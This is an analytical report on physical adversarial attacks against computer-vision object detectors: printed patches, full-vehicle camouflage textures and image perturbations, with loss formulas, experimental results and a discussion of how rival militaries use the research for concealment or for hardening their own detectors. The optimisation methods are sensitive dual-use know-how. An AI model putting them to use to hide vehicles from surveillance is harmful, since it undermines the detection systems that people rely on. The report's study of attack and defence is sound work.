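# Published Attacks on Machine Vision and What Rival Militaries Learn from Them

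## How a printed pattern can fool an object detector

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score. Militaries want them because drones and satellites take far more pictures than analysts can look at.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed from a model's own responses, that makes the model err when the pattern is in view. Adversarial camouflage spreads such a pattern over the whole surface of a vehicle or garment so that it works from many angles. In both of these physical attacks, the attacker changes the object itself, not the stored image. Belgian researchers hid people from a detector with a cardboard patch in 2019, and by 2026 zebra-striped Russian trucks had appeared in the war in Ukraine. Anyone can read the scientific papers on these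 attacks, including rival militaries, which may use them to make their own detectors harder to fool or to hide from someone else's.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how a popular detector, YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once"), draws boxes around objects. The model divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 candidates per image, most of which contain no object. For each candidate, it predicts a position and size, a box confidence (the estimated probability that the box contains an object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. Finally, non-max suppression deletes boxes that overlap heavily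 with a higher-scoring one, so that a truck gets one box rather than several.

Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. They also score each detection and discard those below a cut-off, so a pattern hides an object by lowering its score below that cut-off.

In a hypothetical example, a detector processes an overhead photograph of a truck and discards any box that scores below 0.5. The best box around the truck has a box confidence of 0.90 and a probability of 0.91 for "truck". The score is their product, 0.82, so the truck appears in the output. A printed sheet laid on the truck's roof leaves the class probability at 0.91 but lowers the box confidence to 0.34, which reduces the score to 0.31. The detector then discards the box along with hundreds of empty ones. A person who opened the image would still see the truck,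 but an operator who looked only at the list of detections would have no sign that anything was there.

The attacker has to lower the score of every box on the truck. Suppose that, without the printed sheet, a slightly worse box scores 0.60 and non-max suppression deletes it as a duplicate. If the pattern removes only the best box, non-max suppression no longer deletes the second one, and the detector still finds the truck.

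An operator could also lower the threshold to 0.3 and recover the truck, but the detector would then raise more false alarms from sheds and bushes. Lowering the threshold can raise recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but it usually reduces precision, the share of its detections that are real. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the average precision for that class of object. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, is the mean of these areas over all classes. A pattern can lower mAP either by hiding objects or by producing false boxes, so recall at the threshold in actual use is a more direct measure of hiding.

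### From faint noise to printed stickers

The research began with classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would switch a classifier's label. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice. In one set of examples, the classifier labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Each change was made for one image, and the attacker needed direct access to the pixels. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern could change the label of almost any photograph it was added to, and that the same pattern also worked on other networks.

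Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a conspicuous pattern instead of a faint one, printed it as a sticker on an ordinary colour printer and put it on a table next to a banana. A classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern. Of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, a classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else incorrect and 2 as a turtle. A baseball they designed to pass for espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard report for policymakers, describes the turtle as fooling "object detectors", but the model was a classifier, which labels an image without locating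 the objects in it.

Detectors looked harder to fool than classifiers. In July 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois wrote in a paper's title that there was "no need to worry" about such attacks on the detectors of self-driving cars. They had changed their minds by December, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described attacks that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO. They found this surprising because a detector has to search for its own box and places it imprecisely, which should disrupt a carefully aligned pattern. The attacks needed large changes to the image. This is consistent with *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which describes detectors as generally more robust than classifiers to tiny pixel changes. Theorists still study invisible noise, but the attacks that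 matter for trucks and people are ones that a camera can pick up and, usually, a person can see.

### How researchers compute the pattern

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, the Belgian work with the cardboard patch, give a clear statement of the method. With slightly different symbols, the task is to choose the pattern P that makes this sum as small as possible:

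E{ S(A(P, x, t)) } + α·N(P) + β·V(P)

Here x is a photograph that contains the target, and t is a random choice of angle, distance and light. A pastes the pattern onto the target under those conditions. S is the highest score the detector then gives the target in any box, and E averages this score over many photographs and random conditions. N penalises colours a printer cannot produce, V penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the researchers set the weights α and β by trial.

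A program starts with a pattern of random pixels, pastes it onto a batch of photographs, and runs the detector to get its scores. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the score would change if each pixel of the pattern became slightly lighter or darker. It shifts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats the process with the new pattern. The detector's internal weights stay fixed throughout. Ordinary training uses the same method to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed.

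A printed pattern can work in a street because attackers optimize its average effect across many variations in how it appears. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called "expectation over transformation", because earlier adversarial images stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise and varied the brightness and contrast. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns failed when the target, a stop sign, moved from its original place in the image, because a detector uses an object's surroundings and a sign that moves also falls into different cells of the detector's grid. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the computation.

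Athalye and colleagues report that for a pattern to work under a wider range of conditions, it generally has to change the object's surface more. A pattern that has to work from many angles and distances will therefore tend to be bold, which makes it easier for a person to spot.

N, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour the printer can make. Without this penalty, the computation may produce a green that a monitor can display but the printer can't reproduce. Brown and colleagues left it out, and suspected that this might explain why their printed sticker was less effective against a phone image-recognition app than similar patches had been in digital tests.

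V, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a step from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.7 to V and a step from 0.2 to 0.25 adds 0.05, so penalising V tends to produce smooth areas rather than speckle. From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring points and turns speckle into a flat average. Eykholt and colleagues first tried a different penalty and got very pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. Using total variation made the patterns work from farther away.

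Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*, examined 114 papers and saw two central difficulties in the field. One is the gap between the pattern on the screen and the manufactured object, which N and V address. The other is that the observer may use any camera, in any weather, from any side. The average E addresses this, but only for the conditions the attacker thought to simulate.

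### Hiding an object and creating a false one

Peng and colleagues list three errors that an attacker can aim for: the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class, or finds an object where there is none. *NaturalAE* (2020) calls the first a "hiding attack" and the third an "appearing attack". Armies have long done both, using camouflage to hide and decoys to create false targets. The Belfer Center's opening analogy is the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in England before D-Day, which made German analysts count an army that did not exist.

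The same computation, with a different goal, can make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Eykholt and colleagues first raised the box confidence at the sticker's location above 0.2, then raised the probability of "stop sign". Once that probability exceeded one half, the product of the two values passed their threshold of 0.1 and the detector drew a box. With several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers had spent much less effort on this than on hiding real signs, and the effect varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

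Making a detector report objects that aren't there can also help someone hide. The Belfer Center describes an attacker who triggers repeated false alarms until the operators stop trusting the system and switch it off, so a real intruder can pass.

A classifier gives only one label, so a prominent enough toaster sticker can make it report a toaster instead of a banana. A detector can report both, and Brown and colleagues expected the sticker to add a toaster without hiding the other objects. Later work showed that a patch can have a broader effect. *NaturalAE* cites Lee and colleagues, whose printed patch prevented another YOLO model from detecting any object in the image. A pattern designed to suppress boxes can evidently hide objects it does not cover, at least from some models.

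### What the attacker has to know

The gradient calculation above is a white-box attack, meaning it requires the detector itself, with all its internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target model, so they compute the pattern on another model and hope it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. The Belfer Center describes cases between these two. An attacker without the model may have its training data and can use it to build a copy. Without that data, the attacker may be able to collect similar data, or at least send images to the model and record its outputs. An attacker with none of these options is left with trial and error.

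Military detectors are not usually available for download, so a rival army's attack depends almost entirely on transfer, which means that images altered to fool one network also fool another. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues computed altered images of handwritten digits on one small network and fed them to another. Images computed on a network with two layers of 200 units gave a similar 100-unit network an error rate of 20.3%, while the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise gave an error rate of 0% on both networks, so the transfer was real, but most of the altered images failed to fool the second network.

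In the stop-sign experiments, Eykholt and colleagues used YOLO v2 to design a full-size printed poster and a pair of rectangular stickers. They filmed the altered signs while approaching from 30 feet. To compare detectors, they ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. The figures are the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Printed attack | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (black-box) |
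|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on the unfamiliar detector as on the one it was designed to fool. Outdoors, its success on the unfamiliar detector fell by more than half, and the stickers failed in four frames out of five. These figures may still overstate the attack's effect. The Faster R-CNN program used a default threshold of 0.8, so a sign could score fairly high and still be left out of its output, and the team did not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. The team also tested the detectors alone, whereas a working system would combine many frames before acting. The team notes that poor light, long distance or a sharp angle can obscure the details on which the pattern depends.

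The Belfer Center's statement that patterns made on copy models are "easily transferable" therefore seems too strong for printed objects outdoors. Similarly, the sticker that Brown and colleagues tested with their phone app worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Researchers have been trying to improve transfer ever since, as in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026).

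### Two questions about who gains

A paper that shows how to make such a pattern also shows how to make training images for a defence. Szegedy and colleagues did both in 2013. They mixed a changing pool of attacked examples into the training data of a small digit-recognition network and got the test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard safeguard against overfitting and about 1.3% with a better one. They measured those errors on ordinary digits, so the results show somewhat better recognition but not whether the network resisted attacks better. The practice has since become adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify attacked images correctly by training on them. *PBCAT* (2025) applies it to detectors and discusses attacks including the Belgian patch and later adversarial clothing. Adversarial training is one form of hardening, meaning any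 change that makes a vision system harder to fool, from retraining to extra sensors.

Published methods also spread between countries quickly and easily. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a patch could be shared over the internet for others to print, and they included a printable copy in their appendix. A review in a Chinese-language journal by Peng and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing reprints the objectives used by Brown's team at Google and Eykholt's largely American group. The review gives trustworthy deep learning as its aim and lists civilian funders. It is good evidence that the methods spread internationally, but it doesn't show what any military has done with them.

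For a rival, then, one paper offers two lessons, and the side whose researchers published it can learn the same two.

| | Hiding | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's side | Disguises its own vehicles against the rival's detectors | Retrains its own detectors on the published pattern |
| Rival | Disguises its own vehicles against the publisher's detectors | Retrains its own detectors on the published pattern |

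People who ask which effect of publication dominates may be asking one of two questions. One is whether publication does more to make vehicles on both sides harder to find (hiding) or to make detectors on both sides harder to fool (hardening), which compares the columns. The other is whether the rival or the publisher gains more, which compares the rows.

Whether a published pattern helps hiding more than hardening does not determine which side benefits. If the pattern lowers the scores of every detector and nobody finds a quick remedy, it helps hiding more. A side with thousands of trucks to conceal and few drones then benefits, and a rival that relies on drones to find trucks loses, whichever of them published the paper. If retraining takes a week and works, the paper helps hardening more, but the publisher may still be worse off if its own detectors already resisted the pattern, because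 only the rival's detectors have improved. A side's gains also depend on what the other does next, since a disguise that works against today's detector is useful only until the detector's owner retrains it.

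## From a Belgian person patch to military camouflage research

Before 2019, researchers who attacked object detectors with printed patterns mostly chose stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothes, size, pose and the direction they face. Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, tried to find a single pattern that would hide any person. Sixteen months later, the Dutch defence research organisation TNO published a version of their method that hid aircraft in overhead images. Since then, researchers with military uses in mind have mainly tried to make such patterns less conspicuous.

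### A cardboard square that hides a person

The Leuven patch was about 40 cm square, and a person held it in front of their body. It targeted YOLO v2, a detector trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The team computed the pattern on photographs of pedestrians from another public collection, Inria, and placed it at the centre of each person. The detector located the people, so nobody had to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could therefore use any footage, including footage of the place they wanted to enter, and the team presumed that a pattern made from that footage would work better there.

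The team tried lowering the box confidence, the class probability and the product of the two. They compared the resulting patterns with a square of random noise, using a detection threshold of 0.4.

| Pattern pasted on the person | Share of people still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the class probability | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower the product | 39.31% |
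| Computed to lower the box confidence | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by definition because the team counted only the people the detector had found in the unaltered photographs. Random noise hid about 13% of them by covering part of the body. Lowering the class probability did only ten percentage points better than noise. A pattern that makes "person" less likely tends to make another class more likely, and one pattern came to resemble a teddy bear, which the detector then reported. The team expected such a pattern to transfer badly to detectors without a teddy bear class, which presumably include most military ones. Lowering the box confidence avoided this problem and worked best.

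All these figures come from patterns pasted into stored images. The team also printed the pattern and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it seemed "to work quite well" if held in the right position, but they didn't count the frames in which it worked. They found that their patterns transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

Thys and colleagues warned that an intruder might walk past security cameras undetected if the system relies on a person detector to raise the alarm. They released their code and suggested that a T-shirt print could make its wearer "virtually invisible" to cameras that use YOLO. They didn't mention military uses.

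### From pedestrians to aircraft

In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues applied the method to aircraft seen from above. Most of the team worked at TNO, with co-authors from the Dutch Ministry of Defence and from universities in the Netherlands and Belgium. Lars Aurdal and colleagues had already given such patterns a military use in 2019, when they computed patches that made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian.

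The TNO team expected operators to look only at what a detector had picked out of drone footage. Camouflage nets are slow to put over a large object such as an aircraft and can leave a recognisable outline, while a small printed sheet might fool the detector. The table shows what the team took from Leuven and what they changed.

| | Leuven, 2019 | TNO, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLO v2, trained on everyday photographs | YOLO v2, trained on aerial images |
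| Images | Pedestrians | About 2,800 images from Google Earth and satellites |
| Goal | Lower the box confidence, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes | The same |
| Rotation of the pattern | Up to 20 degrees either way | Full circle |
| Position | Centre of the person | On the aircraft or beside it |
| Visibility to people | Not considered | One version with muted colours |
| Printed test | Filmed, without scores | None |

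The rotation had to change because a parked aircraft can point in any direction, while a pedestrian is nearly always upright. This change gave the finished patterns a roughly circular symmetry. A rival laboratory could have repeated the work at little cost, because the images were public, a copy of YOLO v2 already trained on them was available online, and computing each pattern took about 30 hours on one gaming graphics card.

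The team tested five arrangements against squares of random noise. The sizes below are the sheet's width and height as a share of the box around the aircraft. Average precision without a sheet is again defined as 100%.

| Arrangement | Size | Average precision with noise | Average precision with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large sheet on the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| One small sheet on the aircraft | 10% × 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
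| Two smaller sheets on the aircraft | 7.5% × 7.5% each | 95.4% | 48.9% |
| One small sheet with muted colours | 10% × 10% | 94.3% | 77.4% |
| One large sheet beside the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large sheet had the strongest effect. At a threshold where one detection in five was false, the detector found no aircraft. But random noise of the same size caused nearly half of the fall in average precision, so that part came from covering the aircraft. The small sheet is better evidence that the pattern itself works. It took up 1% of the area of the box, and noise of that size did almost nothing, but the pattern lowered average precision by 56 points more than the noise did. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small size, it was much less effective than the pattern computed for that size, leaving average precision at 70.3%.

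The team added every sheet digitally. They thought a printed one was "likely to have a similar effect", and pointed to experiments with printed patterns on people, including those in Leuven. This is weak support because the Leuven team had not measured the pattern's effect in their film, and a sheet on an aircraft seen from a satellite would usually occupy far fewer pixels than a board held up to a camera.

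Adhikari and colleagues also tested only one detector, although they noted that an army wouldn't know which detector its opponent was using. Earlier evidence was mixed on whether a pattern designed to fool one detector would fool another. The Leuven patches had done poorly against Faster R-CNN, but Wu and colleagues later fooled it with patterns computed on YOLO and printed on a sweater.

The same team was building a defence, a tool to flag possible patches to an operator, whose judgements would then help to harden the detector. The team expected attack and defence to develop together, as they already had at TNO.

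### The trouble with bright colours

The sheet with muted colours shows a problem for anyone who wants to use these patterns in a war. To get it, the TNO team added a measure of colourfulness to the sum that the program minimises:

C = √(σ²(rg) + σ²(yb)) + 0.3·√(μ²(rg) + μ²(yb))

For each pixel, rg is the red value minus the green value, and yb is the average of red and green minus blue. These differences have standard deviation σ and mean μ over the pattern. A grey pixel has equal amounts of all three colours, so both differences are zero and an entirely grey pattern has C = 0. A bright sheet that fools the detector may still catch the eye of anyone who looks at the image. Penalising C gave a duller pattern, but the detector's average precision rose from 37.8% to 77.4%.

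In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022), of the University of New South Wales in Canberra, considered TNO's patches too conspicuous for a military to use. They adjusted their patch both to increase the detector's errors and to bring its colours closer to those of the part of the photograph it covered, using a measure of how different two colours look to a person. They built the attack on an open-source library and tested it on Faster R-CNN. Their patch lowered the mAP for aircraft to 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for a standard patch and 68.6% for a plain white square. Its colour distance from the original image was about a third smaller than the standard patch's.

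The word "imperceptible" in the title overstates the result. In another run, the researchers gave colour matching more weight by making only one round in four a deception round. The colour distance fell by about another two thirds, but the mAP rose to 67.6%, so the patch hid the aircraft no better than the white square. The experiment was also entirely digital and used only five photographs, with a separate patch for each. Wise and Plested recommended a black-box test, since an adversary's algorithm "will most likely be unknown". Like TNO, they thought their work could be used to protect aircraft from detectors and for adversarial training. They also worried that insurgents could use it.

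TNO returned to the subject with an attack that alters the camera image instead of the vehicle. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) laid a nearly invisible pattern over the entire image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also needs access to the camera or its output to apply the pattern. This makes it a cyberattack rather than camouflage, and the researchers call it a worst case that military security makes unlikely.

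They used public footage of nine vehicles, including a Soviet T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, driving in circles between 1 and 4.5 km from the camera. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on this footage, computed the pattern using only the BMP-2 and the SUV, and tested it on the other seven vehicles. The abstract reports a median reduction in mAP of more than 95%, which is correct for daytime infrared, but the attack was weaker on the other recordings.

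| Camera | Mean mAP before | Mean mAP after | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% |

The abstract gives the same figure of more than 95% for a pattern computed at 1,500 m and tested at other distances. The median of the paper's results by distance is about 90%, which is still a large effect. Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP by less than 1%, so the computed pattern clearly caused the failures. But the patterns were much less effective on footage from a different type of sensor. The pattern for daytime infrared reduced mAP by only 29% on visible-light footage, and the pattern for visible light reduced it by 7% on daytime infrared and 2% at night. Even an attacker who has stolen a copy of one detector may therefore be unable to fool another that uses a different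 sensor.

### Patterns in camouflage colours

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, deals with the colour problem differently. The researchers fixed the palette, such as woodland or desert colours, before they computed anything. A Voronoi diagram starts with scattered points called seeds and gives every other point the colour of its nearest seed. The result is a mosaic of straight-edged shapes that resembles "splinter" camouflage. The program then moves only the seeds. With 256 seeds, it adjusts 512 coordinates, while an ordinary pattern of the same size, 256 by 256 pixels, has 196,608 colour values to adjust.

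If the borders between colours were perfectly sharp, the program would have no gradient to follow. Each pixel p therefore takes a mixture of the seeds' colours, in which seed i has the weight

wᵢ(p) = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to seed i, and τ controls how sharp the borders are. The researchers set τ to 0.001. Suppose the pattern is one unit wide and a pixel lies 0.100 from a green seed and 0.102 from a brown one, with all other seeds much farther away. The pixel is then 88% green and 12% brown. If the brown seed moves to a distance of 0.110, the pixel becomes almost entirely green. Because the colours near a border change smoothly as the seeds move, the program can work out which way to move them to lower the detector's score.

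The team computed the patterns on one version of YOLOv10 and compared them with random mosaics in the same colours. Their measure of average precision also depends on how accurately the boxes are placed, so the figures aren't comparable with TNO's. When they pasted a square of the pattern on people in everyday photographs, much as the Leuven team had, average precision fell only from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.42. When they then covered all the clothes of computer-generated people, average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 with random mosaics, depending on the palette, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with the computed patterns.

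The patterns also worked on other versions of YOLO, from 9 to 12, reducing average precision by a mean of about 0.37. The mean drop for each model ranged from 0.18 to 0.51. The researchers call this a black-box test, but all the models belonged to the YOLO family and were trained on the same public photographs. An army's own detector would probably differ more.

The pattern also depended on its exact colours. When the team recoloured a mosaic with another palette, nearly all of the effect disappeared, and changing a single colour could weaken it by up to 0.17 in average precision. A pattern computed for woodland colours could not simply be reprinted in desert colours, and fading or mud might weaken it too. The team didn't print any patterns, and they say they "do not claim physical stealth". They claim that people can't tell the computed mosaics from ordinary ones, but report no test with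 human observers.

They presented the work at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026. In their words, adversarial camouflage is "both a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat if exploited by adversaries". They suggest that defence organisations use the patterns for adversarial training and to find weaknesses in their own detectors. The code is public, so other armies can do the same.

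### Who reads these papers

Several military publications cite or draw on this research. In Ukraine, Tsybulia and Volokyta (2023) reviewed it in *Ways to mask military objects from detection by artificial intelligence systems*, for specialists who camouflage equipment and positions. Serhii Tsybulia works at the National Defence University and Artem Volokyta at a technical university in Kyiv. They cite Szegedy and colleagues, Brown's sticker, Eykholt's stop signs and Athalye's turtle, along with papers on patterns for cars and on clothing that hides people from infrared detectors. They also reprint TNO's picture of an aircraft with a patch next to an object under a camouflage net. They don't cite the Leuven paper, so its method may have reached them through TNO.

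Tsybulia and Volokyta leave out some of the qualifications in the studies they cite. They write that TNO's patch can reduce a detector's performance by up to 47%, which matches the 47-point gap between TNO's large patch and random noise, but they don't mention that TNO had added the patches digitally. They also recommend coating objects with a patterned aerogel, a light insulating material, which they say reduced a detector's performance by 64.6%, but the study they cite had tested clothing worn by people. An officer who read only their review could easily expect more from these patterns than the experiments support.

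In the United States, someone asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), which answers technical questions for the defence community, how to deceive AI on the battlefield. Piner and Motes (2021) report in *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* that the inquirer wanted to field robust target recognition and also saw a need to hide from an adversary's. The centre compiled its answer from open sources, and the options included "specialized images to confuse AI/ML". It featured the question in its newsletter the following January (DSIAC, 2022). The inquiry is direct evidence that one reader may want to learn from the same papers both how to hide from machine vision and how to harden it. The centre also distributes the vehicle footage that TNO used in 2024.

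Yu and Chopra, at the US Army's engineering research centre, ran a small experiment for *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which cites Athalye and colleagues among its predecessors. They used a smartphone to photograph 1/35-scale plastic models of a Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier, then tested how changes to the models' appearance affected a neural network. They call the work "an initial foray", and it shows that an army needs little equipment to begin this kind of research.

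Other military writers have covered the subject more broadly. In *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance*, Schwegmann and Hübner (2024) surveyed ways to conceal one's own units from an enemy's AI. One is to find out which features of a vehicle a model relies on and cover them. Another is "dual attribute" camouflage, meant to fool both the model and a human observer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) explained several kinds of attack to readers of West Point's Modern War Institute, using target identification as their example, and concluded that a human must stay involved whenever a military uses AI.

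*The Navy Must Learn to Hide from Algorithms*, published in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in May 2022, urges the US Navy to revive the "dazzle" paint that Allied ships wore in the First World War to make it hard for submarine captains to judge their direction. The article proposes paint and removable structures that would confuse Chinese recognition systems, and cites civilian experiments on road signs and on glasses frames that fooled face recognition. The U.S. Naval Institute is a private society whose contributors write in a personal capacity, so the article doesn't show what the Navy has decided to do.

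### What a reader still lacks

Military readers can use much of this research. The Leuven, Canberra and Fraunhofer teams all released their code, and the images and many of the detectors are also public. The failures are useful too, because a laboratory can learn from TNO's results before it starts that muted colours and sheets beside the aircraft are much less effective.

The papers can't supply the opponent's detector. Tsybulia and Volokyta note that an army usually doesn't know the enemy's models and has no access to the images from its drones, missiles or satellites. They therefore consider only physical attacks practical, which rules out an attack like TNO's of 2024. According to the *Proceedings* article, the Navy would likewise have to work with "best-guess models". The guess may be partly right, since developers often take a popular model such as YOLO and retrain only its last layers,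 as the Ukrainian article explains. But none of these papers reports a test on a detector that a rival army uses.

The reader also lacks the feedback that makes the method work. In the laboratory, the program receives the detector's score after every small change to the pattern. Tsybulia and Volokyta point out that an army at war can judge the effect only from indirect signs, such as what the enemy does next. A painted truck may survive a week because the pattern worked or because no drone came near it.

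The TNO, Canberra and Fraunhofer teams also didn't test any printed patterns outdoors, where distance alone can defeat one. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether such attacks are practical. Armies may know little more about their own systems. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported a warning from officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that there was no way to assess deployed military AI for its vulnerability to cyberattack.

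The *Proceedings* article found plenty of public research on fooling models that process images and sound, but none on models that process radar signals, and concluded that defence laboratories would have to develop those methods themselves. Armies might have to do the same for image models if attacks on them were not openly published. Tsybulia and Volokyta recommend restricting access to the models, algorithms and training data of Ukraine's military AI systems so that opponents have less to study. This secrecy mainly hampers people who want to hide from a detector, because an army that wants to harden its own detector already has the model and the training data, and can check the score after every change.

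## Vehicle camouflage from Chinese defence-linked institutes

A flat patch on a vehicle faces only one way, so a street-level camera can't see one on a truck's roof, and one on the door looks narrow and distorted from the front. Chinese researchers, some at military institutes, have therefore computed textures that cover a whole vehicle, so that part of the pattern is visible from every side. Others have adapted patches to hide military equipment from reconnaissance software and small drones.

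### How to compute a texture for a whole vehicle

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2022, described the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack. The first author was at Zhejiang University, and the other seven were at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, the research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team chose an ordinary car as its target because camera surveillance of vehicles is common, and didn't discuss military uses.

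The Leuven team could paste a flat pattern onto a photograph, but a car's surface is curved, so the program has to calculate where each part of the pattern will appear in the image. It uses a 3D model made up of a mesh M, which describes the car's shape, and a texture T, an image that wraps around the mesh like paint. The computation has five steps.

1. The program takes a picture I of a car in a simulated city. The pictures came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. There were 12,500 for training, from many angles and distances, each with a record of the camera's position θ.
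2. A renderer R draws the 3D car with the current texture, as seen from the same position: O = R(M, T; θ).
3. A separate neural network finds the car's pixels in the original picture and produces a mask m, which is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The program uses it to put the painted car into the original scene: I′ = m·O + (1 − m)·I.
4. The detector, YOLOv3, processes the new picture I′, and the program calculates a loss from the result.
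5. The program traces the loss back through the detector, the combined picture and the renderer to find out how each point of the texture affected it. It adjusts the texture and starts again with other pictures.

The fifth step requires a renderer that gradients can pass through. CARLA's own renderer produces a picture but can't calculate how the picture would change if a point on the door became slightly redder. CAMOU, an earlier method, used that renderer, so it required training another network to imitate the whole process from painting to detection, then attacking the imitation. Wang and colleagues used a "neural renderer", which supplies the gradients directly.

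A picture taken from the right doesn't show the left door, so adjusting the camouflage over the whole body requires pictures from all around the car. The team left the windows, tyres and lights unchanged.

The loss, which the program makes as small as possible, has four terms:

L = α·L(overlap) + β·L(box) + γ·L(class) + μ·L(smooth)

L(box) is the box confidence, as in the Leuven work, and L(class) is the probability of "car". L(overlap) is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover, so lowering it pushes the predicted box off the car. L(smooth) is a smoothness penalty like Leuven's. The weights were 0.05, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0.

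Lowering the box confidence alone, which had worked best in Leuven, was the least effective approach here. It made YOLOv5 miss or mislabel 46% of the cars it had previously found, compared with 83% for the class probability alone and 88% for all the terms together. The Leuven team had tested their patch on the detector they used to compute it, whereas Wang and colleagues computed the texture on YOLOv3 and tested it on other detectors. Box confidence may be a poor target for an attacker who doesn't know which detector the opponent uses.

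### From a simulated car to a toy

The team compared FCA with earlier textures on four detectors they had not used to compute it. One earlier texture, DAS, originally covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, so the team also made a version that covered the whole car. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of simulated pictures in which the detector correctly found the car, followed by the percentage for photographs of a toy car.

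| Texture | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 92 / 100 | 86 / 89 | 82 / 78 | 89 / 97 |
| CAMOU, one pattern repeated over the car | 74 / 72 | 70 / 44 | 74 / 41 | 76 / 53 |
| DAS, parts of the car | 73 / 100 | 62 / 65 | 69 / 52 | 70 / 68 |
| DAS, whole car | 61 / 94 | 51 / 43 | 50 / 44 | 52 / 46 |
| FCA | 32 / 65 | 34 / 24 | 29 / 29 | 31 / 29 |

In the simulator, extending DAS to the whole car reduced detection by a further 11 to 19 percentage points. FCA reduced it by another 17 to 28 points while covering a similar area, so its advantage didn't come from coverage alone. TNO had tested sheets with a random pattern, but the team didn't test a car painted with one, so some of the reduction may come from the paint being unusual. However, CAMOU and full-car DAS also look unusual, and they had less effect.

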